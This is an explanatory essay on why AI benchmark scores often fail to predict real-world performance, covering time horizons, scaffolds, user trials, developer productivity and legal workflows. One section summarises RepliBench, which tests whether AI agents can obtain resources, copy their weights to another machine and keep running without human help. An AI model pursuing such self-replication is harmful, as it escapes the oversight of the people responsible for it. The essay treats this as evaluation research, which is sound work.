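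Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier turns with one that contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after an error-free record, got worse after a flawed one. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. A possible explanation is that language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which is another mistake when the text is full of them.

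Self-conditioning doesn't affect the chance of a perfect run, because it begins only after the first mistake. It matters when a task can still succeed despite some mistakes. For example, the billing model might have to correct 200 invoices, with staff able to fix a few bad ones. If its errors are independent, a typical batch might contain two or three bad invoices. With self-conditioning, most batches might be clean and a few might contain dozens of errors.

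Reasoning before each answer largely removed the effect. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether the record was correct or entirely wrong. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the effect is probably weaker in them. However, Sinha and colleagues also found it in more realistic agent tasks, such as simulated online shopping.

In another test, the models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and be right at least 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, accuracy per step would be about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude Sonnet 4. An evaluator would need many thousands of single-step items to detect that difference. The test is artificial, since a company would use a calculator for such sums. Sinha and colleagues consider success on it necessary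 but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### Time horizons and hazard rates

Real tasks seldom consist of equal steps that an evaluator can count. METR's time horizon instead measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of success. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs, not the time the model works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

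Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that success falls as tasks get longer because an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute a human would take to do the task. The chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far, is called the *hazard rate*. If the hazard rate is constant, the time horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent with a horizon of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

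One would expect this if a task were a long chain of equally risky steps, with no recovery from errors. Under that assumption, the 80% horizon would also be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. People did better on long tasks than the assumption implies. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would mean a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

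Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change over time:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*κ*)

*S* is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and *λ* (lambda) sets the time scale. As the task goes on, the hazard stays constant if *κ* (kappa) is 1, falls if it is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of *κ* were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this evidence in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 and gave up the constant hazard rate.

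The choice of curve matters most when the required reliability is high. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. METR uses a log-logistic curve, and the one in the table has a slope of 1.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 52 seconds | 19 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, *κ* = 0.6 | 3 seconds | 9 minutes | 20% |
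| Log-logistic | 36 seconds | 15 minutes | 20% |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves agree for four-hour tasks, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 12. Hamilton found that each fitted seven of the 14 models better, so we can't tell from the data which is right. A company that needs its billing repairs to work 99% of the time should measure their success rate directly on its own tasks, because it can't reliably calculate that rate from a 50% horizon.

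### Easy tasks and hard tasks in the same average

A falling hazard curve for the whole set of tasks doesn't show that the hazard falls within any one task. Suppose half the tasks are easy for the agent, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour without failing, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks (81% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones). The second hour therefore looks much safer than the first, although the hazard is constant in every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

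Zhao proves that METR's usual curve, when its slope is 1 or less, is compatible with either a constant or a rising hazard within tasks, so measuring the same curve more precisely could not rule out either one. Repeated runs provide more information. In the example, two attempts at the same one-hour task have a 41% chance of both succeeding, which is also the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. These two chances are equal whenever the hazard is constant within each task. If the hazard rises, the two one-hour attempts are more likely to both succeed than the two-hour attempt is to succeed, because neither includes a second hour, when the hazard is higher.

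Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model. In the older of two data releases, runs launched at different times suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the newer release, such runs suggested a rising hazard for three of the five leading models with enough of them. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and only tasks that METR had timed on people, none of the ten leading models in the newer release showed a clear rise.

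The test also assumes that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer. METR's data can't confirm this because they don't include any task at more than one length. Longer tasks may be harder for AI than the time humans take on them suggests. To tell the two explanations apart, evaluators would have to run the same task at several lengths, many times each.

OpenAI's figures don't fit a single constant hazard either. *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 46% would have fallen to about 21%. But success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code, so a mixture of easy and hard work could explain the slower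 decline.

### How precise the horizons are

Time horizon estimates for the strongest models are very uncertain because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 set has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take a person at least eight hours, and METR (2026) had human timings for only five of them. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set.

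The estimates also depend on tasks far from the horizon. In a research note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted logistic curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. A higher 50% horizon therefore does not always mean a more capable model.

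In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. If a job includes one step of this kind, a long time horizon on coding tasks may be a poor predictor of whether a model can finish the job.

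### Scoring the stages of a dangerous task

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often have only scores for separate stages, because they can't safely test the whole chain. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests whether AI agents could copy themselves and keep running without human help. RepliBench has 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four areas: obtaining money and computing power, getting a copy of the model's weights, installing it on another computer, and keeping it running there. The institute tested five models.

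The best of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine when the institute counted only the hardest versions. Models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, but could already do many of the parts and were improving quickly. The models are now old, but the method still shows how much the overall result depends on the way evaluators combine the stages.

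An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts has a 6.7% chance of succeeding on a single attempt. If it had this ability in each of the four areas, it would complete the whole chain 6% of the time with ten attempts at each stage, but 0.002% of the time with one attempt at each. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on whether a failed attempt would alert someone, which can't be determined from an isolated test score.

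A person may also do the stage that the model can't. CSIS compares the money, staff, materials or expertise an actor already has to a partly built ladder, to which AI adds some of the missing rungs. Suppose a plan has three stages and AI raises the chance of success at the second from 10% to 50%. For an organisation that succeeds at each of the other two 90% of the time, the chance of completing the plan rises from 8% to 41%. For a novice with a 10% chance at each, it rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. Both become five times as likely to succeed, but expected harm increases far more for the organisation, even though the model's stage scores would be the same in both cases.

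Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* replaces multiplication with minimum levels. The security company measures a model's success rate at each difficulty level and defines the model's capability as the level where that rate drops to a chosen threshold, such as 10%. For each threat, it then lists alternative sets of minimum capabilities, and a model that meets any one set counts as a risk. This allows for different routes to the same threat and prevents a high score in an irrelevant skill from hiding the lack of a necessary one. But a model that meets a set isn't necessarily likely to succeed. If it were exactly at a 10% threshold on four independent stages, it would complete all four once in 10,000 tries on average. The method is therefore better for deciding which models need closer study than for estimating how often harm will occur.

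Other researchers do estimate the probabilities. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the research organisation SaferAI built nine models of cyberattacks, each divided into stages. Human experts, using the Delphi technique, and language models simulating experts estimated how a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. The researchers combined these estimates in a simulation that repeatedly drew a value for each quantity from the range the experts considered plausible and calculated the resulting harm. This produced a range of outcomes instead of one figure.

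Such a model makes its assumptions visible, and a critic can change one stage and recalculate the total. The weak point is converting a benchmark score into a real-world probability, which depends mostly on judgement, as the category weights in the US Army's WEI/WUV system did. Errors in the same direction also multiply. If experts overestimate the chance of success at each of four stages by 20%, the product is about twice as high as it should be. A simulation that draws each stage independently understates this uncertainty because it lets high and low errors cancel out. Records of real attacks could help correct the estimates, but many victims never report attacks, and failed attempts often go unnoticed.

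Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, shows uneven progress across stages. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

How much an improvement at one stage adds to the risk depends on the attacker's route. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw, and the model raises the chance of exploiting it from 20% to 60%. The chance of completing both stages rises from 2% to 6%. If the attacker already knows of a flaw that the victim hasn't fixed, they can skip the first stage, and the chance of success rises from 20% to 60%. An average of the two stage scores would rise by 20 percentage points in either case.

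The scores must also come from the same system. Barry notes that some of the less impressive results for Mythos Preview, including METR's time horizon and the UK AI Security Institute's first results, came from an early version that seems to have been notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched. An analyst who combined one stage's score from the early version with another's from the launched version would get a risk estimate that applies to neither.

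## From a tested model to a deployed system

Even when all the scores come from the same version of a model, the insurance company won't use that model on its own. It will run the model inside a scaffold, its staff will describe the faults and read the answers, and its programmers will have to approve each repair before customers benefit from it. The scaffold, the staff and the programmers can each raise or lower performance.

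Suppose the model repairs 70 of every 100 faults in a test. The company's scaffold lets it run the billing system's automatic checks and try again, which raises the figure to 85. Staff leave an important detail out of one complaint in five, and the model succeeds half as often on those complaints, so the figure falls to about 77. If 100 faults come in each week and the programmers have time to review only 60 repairs, customers get about 46 good repairs a week, and would get only 60 even if the model and the instructions were perfect.

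### The same model in different scaffolds

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes results reported by the developers of AgentFlow, a program that searches for better scaffolds, which many researchers call harnesses. With the same model, success on 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer ranged from about 20% to about 80% across publicly ranked scaffolds. This seems to be the widest range anyone has reported. Riegler and colleagues conclude that capability belongs to the model and scaffold together.

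A fourfold range is probably not typical. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found narrower ranges on the official leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of this kind that also has 89 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 58.0% of the tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and 76.4% in another scaffold, Meta-Harness. GPT-5 ranged from 33.9% to 49.6%. These differences are still large, but the best score was only about 1.3 times the worst for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.5 times the worst for GPT-5.

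Leaderboards are also a poor way to isolate the effect of a scaffold, because teams choose what to submit and may have tuned their scaffolds to the benchmark. Some tasks were also faulty, and in May 2026 Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 of its 89. Most of the combinations of model and scaffold that its developers retested scored higher. The largest gain, 12.1%, went to Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, which had been the lowest-scoring combination for that model. Faulty tasks may therefore explain part of Claude Code's low score.

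A controlled comparison has fewer of these problems. *When Agents Fail* (2026) ran four models in each of four scaffolds on all 89 tasks, with four attempts at each task. MiniMax's model scored 18 percentage points higher in a scaffold called OpenCode than in one called DeepAgents, but DeepSeek's model had its best average result in DeepAgents. The scaffold with the best average across models, Pi, was only 1.3 points ahead of OpenCode and was clearly the best for only one of the four models.

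Such reversals cause more trouble for a buyer than a scaffold that helps every model equally. In this invented example, an evaluator tests two models in two scaffolds.

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 66% |
| Model B | 52% | 74% |

Scaffold 2 adds 14 points on average, but 6 to Model A and 22 to Model B. If the insurance company chooses a model by its Scaffold 1 score and then installs Scaffold 2, it will choose Model A and score 8 points lower than it would have with Model B. If Scaffold 2 had added 14 points to both models, the Scaffold 1 scores would have been too low but would have led to the right choice. Scaffolds differ in how they word instructions, what format they require for commands and how much of the earlier work they keep in the model's context, so a model may do badly in a scaffold simply because it is used to another format.

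The choice of scaffold sometimes has little effect on success but a large effect on cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. For each model, success rates differed by no more than eight points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was clearly greater than chance. But the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and customers usually pay for them. Eight points is four of the 50 tasks, so the study can't rule out moderate differences in success. The difference in cost is much too large to be due to chance, and an index of success rates would omit it.

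The model still matters. Terminal-Bench 3.0, the benchmark's newer version, lists each result by model and scaffold. Within Claude Code, success ranged from 5.1% for GLM 5.2 to 33.8% for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol had the top result, 34.4%, in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex. Its lead over Claude Fable 5 equals less than half a task out of 74, and each model ran in its own developer's scaffold, so a buyer can't tell from the ranking which model is better. *Harness-Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by running every model in each of seven scaffolds on 300 tasks.

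A poor scaffold in a test is a form of weak elicitation, which evaluators can correct by improving the scaffold. If the company's own scaffold is poor, a low score with it accurately predicts how the deployed system will perform until the company replaces that scaffold.

### Members of the public with a medical model

The benchmarks above have no users, since the agent receives a complete written task and a program checks the result. The clearest evidence of what users change comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK for a randomised trial. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.)

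Three doctors wrote ten cases that a person might face at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each case. Participants read a case, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups had help from a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a familiar website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

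The researchers also gave the full text of each case directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naming a relevant condition** | | | |
| Model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% |
| **Choosing the right course of action** | | | |
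| Model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant's final answer | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% |

The control group, who looked things up as usual, chose the right course of action about as often as the people with a model. They had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, even though the other group had a model that could name one nearly every time.

The table also shows that, on average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole text, but in only 69% of conversations. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out necessary information, and the participant supplied more later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark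 room.

An even larger loss came after the model had mentioned the right condition. At most about half of the relevant suggestions appeared in the final answers. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant, and participants listed 1.3, of which 39% were relevant. Participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

Part of the gap between the models and the participants may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so answers that named more conditions had more chances to match. A model also has an easier job when it is given a complete case description than when it has to find out what is wrong by talking to someone. These points weaken the comparison with the model alone, but they don't explain why using the models didn't help participants choose what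 to do.

Differences between the models also mostly disappeared when people used them. Tested alone, GPT-4o chose the right course of action 16 points more often than Llama 3, but neither model's users differed significantly from the control group. Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions when tested alone and the best in conversation with users, but each conversation figure is uncertain by about six points, so this reversal could be due to chance.

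Bean and colleagues then checked whether simpler tests would have revealed the problem. They collected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the human pass mark of 60%, but their scores for each topic had little connection with how well people did when they used the models on the matching case. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

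The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act like a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their success rate on each case only weakly predicted how often real people chose the right course of action, and did not predict how often real people named a relevant condition. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and case, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never, while real people varied much more.

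The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it either more or less carefully than they did. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so the models are also old. Newer models may ask better questions, which would address the first loss, and give shorter, clearer answers, which would address the second. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would benefit.

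### Novices in a biology laboratory

A trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested users on physical work. Its full results are less clear-cut than the CSIS guide's summary, which was that AI help had no significant effect on a multistage procedure. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, one group had only the internet and the other had the internet plus the leading models from three companies: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and several from OpenAI, including o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the last few weeks.

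Models like these had done very well on tests. A researcher who worked on the trial notes in a METR post (2026) that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In the laboratory, however, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

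Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. The researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with a small harm or a substantial benefit, but probably not with a benefit as large as the test scores might suggest.

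Hong and colleagues give two explanations for the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. One is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. The other is that benchmarks don't test manual skills, which are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so encouraging participants to ask more questions might not have been enough.

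By contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that on computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. So a model's ability can still improve results when a novice is using it. The model's help seems to carry over better when the answer itself is the product than when someone still has to do physical work based on it.

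Nobody seems to have repeated either the medical trial or the laboratory trial with models from late 2026. The original results are good evidence that a test of the model alone can badly overestimate what people achieve with it, but we can't infer from them how large the gap is today.

Military planners also have reason to take this problem seriously, given Biddle's evidence that how an army uses its weapons can matter more than the weapons themselves. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) propose that a military AI system must meet five separate minimum standards before deployment. One is human readiness, which covers training, procedures and whether operators trust the system too much or too little. Under their proposal, a system with high technical scores would still fail if it confused its operators.

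### Experienced developers

METR found that AI slowed down programmers who had worked on the same software for years, even though they should be much better than novices at recognising a bad answer. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

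Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. A company that asks its staff whether a tool helps could therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

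METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves two hours out of ten, or 20%. If the developer holds back those four tasks, the trial will find no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Some developers couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

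METR thinks the true saving in early 2026 was probably larger than in its first trial, but describes its data as very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a 20% speedup using assumptions chosen to favour AI, and its author does not offer that figure as a best guess.

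### A company that doubled its output

Trials of single tasks can't show what happens when a whole company changes how it works. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its developers to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of *pull requests*, which are proposed sets of code changes that are merged, or added to the main program, once they are approved. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

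The company reached its target, with pull requests per active developer rising from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Some of this increase may have had causes other than AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with the output of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5.

Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, then kept rising with use, and in one analysis took nine months to double. A pilot of a few weeks would have measured little more than the first 12%.

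A target like this gives people a reason to inflate the count, for example by splitting one change into several. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the additional pull requests included a disproportionate number of new features and bug fixes.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise either. This is reassuring but doesn't prove that quality held up, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices that it is bad, and people were looking less closely. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human commented on in writing fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that received an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. In billing software, for example, a fault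 that appears only when a new tax rate takes effect could go unnoticed for months.

Other surveys and records suggest that reviewers outside this company are under pressure too. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78% of 239 respondents said that the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did show a trace. This gap vanished when each contributor counted equally, so a few very active people may account for it.

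The company was also close to an ideal customer for AI tools. It didn't limit how much AI its developers used, and its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. For these reasons, He and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry.

### From code to finished software

More work is needed to turn a merged change into a product that customers use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

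| Stage of production | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

An evaluator would report a gain of 180% by counting commits but 30% by counting releases, for the same developers and tools.

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. Zero would mean not at all. In the power mean, the formula that many capability indices use, this elasticity corresponds to an exponent of −3, which penalizes low scores more than the harmonic mean does.

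With one stage and equal weights, doubling the incoming code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code, or even an unlimited amount, raises it by 26%. Most of the benefit comes from the first doubling, so improving the model's coding score further would add little unless the people at the next stage could also do more.

The 30% figure could understate useful work, because a release may contain more improvements than it used to. To see whether customers got more out of the extra software, Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. More new apps had appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. Either many of the extra apps were poor or customers had not found them yet, and the data can't separate these explanations. The data also leave out software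 that companies write for themselves, such as the insurance company's billing system.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What it measured | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | Time per task | 19% longer |
| METR, from August 2025 | Time per task | 18% shorter (returning developers), 4% shorter (new ones) |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests per developer | About 1.5 times as many |
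| Demirer and colleagues | Commits | 2.8 times as many |
| Demirer and colleagues | Releases | 1.3 times as many |

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. A developer who runs several agents at once can produce more pull requests without finishing any one of them sooner. This way of working caused problems for the second METR trial.

The age of the code also matters. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects that began in 2022 or later. In older projects the rise was 12%, which was not clearly different from zero. The developers in METR's first trial worked on mature projects, where much of what a programmer needs to know may not be written down. Old code alone probably doesn't explain their 19% slowdown. The tools were also weaker in early 2025, and the trial may have been too short for the developers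 to learn to use them well.

METR's trials assigned AI at random, while the other two studies compared people who had chosen when to adopt it. METR's first result is therefore the most trustworthy evidence about cause and effect, but it describes tools that almost nobody uses now. The other two studies are larger and cover newer tools and real working conditions, but their estimates depend more on the method of analysis. When He and colleagues compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, the increase shrank to between 14% and 18% and was no longer clearly different from zero. They think this method understates an effect that grows with use.

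These studies also do not establish how much of the gain came from better models. Three new Claude models came out while He and colleagues were collecting data, and output rose after each one. But output rose just as much after a made-up release date in August 2025, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the models from the general growth in AI use. Demirer and colleagues did find that the effects followed the timing of major releases. Neither study shows how many extra repairs a company should expect from a model that scores ten points higher on a coding test.

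### When a model's score should carry over

A test score is most likely to predict how a model performs in deployment if the company uses the same scaffold as the test, few people handle the model's output before the final result, and errors are found quickly. The task must also resemble the one in the test.

Suppose the insurance company wants to translate its old billing programs into a newer language, and has automatic checks for every function. An evaluator has tested a model on similar programs in the same scaffold, and its translations passed the checks 80% of the time. The company could reasonably expect a result near 80%, because no customer has to describe a problem, no employee has to choose among suggestions, and the scaffold rejects a bad translation within seconds. If the company's programs are unusual, the company will find out in the first week.

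Changing the scaffold makes the forecast less certain, by a few points in some experiments and by nearly 20 in others. The company can easily deal with this uncertainty by rerunning the test in its own scaffold.

The effect of the people using a model is harder to account for. If staff lost a third of every model's correct answers, scores of 90% and 75% would become 60% and 50%, and the better model would still be the better choice. In the medical trial, however, GPT-4o was much better than the other models at choosing a course of action when tested alone, but people using it did not do clearly better than people using the others. For work that depends on conversation, such as finding out from an angry customer what is wrong with a bill, the company would learn more from a small trial with its own staff than from the difference between two models' scores.

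Quick feedback lets the model correct its work and helps the company notice when a score was misleading. The laboratory trial gave the model little chance to correct its work, because participants had to wait days or weeks to learn whether some tasks had worked. In billing, a repair that crashes the program fails at once, but one that rounds a discount incorrectly may pass every automatic check and go unnoticed until customers complain.

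These conditions fit the studies, but no experiment here varied them one at a time. For example, the medical cases involved users and lacked quick checks, unlike the terminal tasks, but the models and the type of work also differed. The conditions can therefore help a company decide when to rely on a published score and when to pay for a trial, but not how much to adjust the score.

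## Testing whether component scores predict deployed performance

To find out how much to adjust a score, the insurance company needs evidence that links scores to results. That evidence usually comes from separate studies. One may link a benchmark to the quality of a model's repairs, while another measures how many bad repairs reviewers catch. Reynolds argues that two well-supported inferences don't automatically form a well-supported chain, so the company can't assume that multiplying the two results is valid.

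### Two sound studies that do not join

Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts, and in another study lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a research tool. Both results could be correct while one memo in five is wrong even after a lawyer has checked it, if the tool misses the case that decides the question on 20% of requests. Neither study measured such misses, because the first supplied the relevant texts and the second counted only invented citations. A law firm relying on these two scores might wrongly conclude that checked memos are nearly always right.

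The sellers of the supposedly hallucination-free legal research tools made a similar mistake. Magesh and colleagues (2025) found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries, and they also found that the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, a failure the advertisements didn't address.

Reynolds looks for such gaps by recording five things about the end of one inference and the start of the next. Reynolds uses the example of an Ontario law firm that wants a tool to draft memos on employment law.

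| | What the benchmark tested | What the firm will use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of a model | The model with a legal database, instructions and a lawyer's review |
| Population | Questions written to a fixed template | Real requests about dismissal terms and notice periods |
| Conditions | Relevant texts supplied | The tool searches the firm's database |
| Outcome | A correct answer | A serious defect left in the final memo |
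| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

Both columns describe "legal tasks", but every row differs, and the firm needs evidence for each difference.

A chain can fail even if all five rows match. In an invented example, lawyers review 100 drafts from each of two systems and catch 90% of the defective ones overall.

| | Defective drafts | Caught in review | Left in final memos | Forecast from the 90% average |
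|---|---|---|---|---|
| System with the higher benchmark score | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| System with the lower benchmark score | 40 | 40 | 0 | 4 |

The weaker system invents citations, which any reviewer can check. The stronger one mostly leaves out relevant cases, and a reviewer can't tell from the memo that they are missing. A firm that combined the benchmark result with the 90% figure would therefore choose the system with more defects in its final memos, even though the benchmark correctly predicts which system writes better drafts and the 90% figure is also correct.

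The firm can avoid the chain by testing the whole workflow on its own files. In Reynolds's worked case, which uses invented results, two lawyers first list the authorities that each memo must cite. The firm decides in advance to accept the tool for a type of request only if no final memo cites a source that can't be found and the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of final memos have a serious defect.

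| Type of request | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a termination clause enforceable? | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Accepted |
| The same, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Undecided |
| How much notice is reasonable? | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Rejected |
| The same, with irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Rejected |

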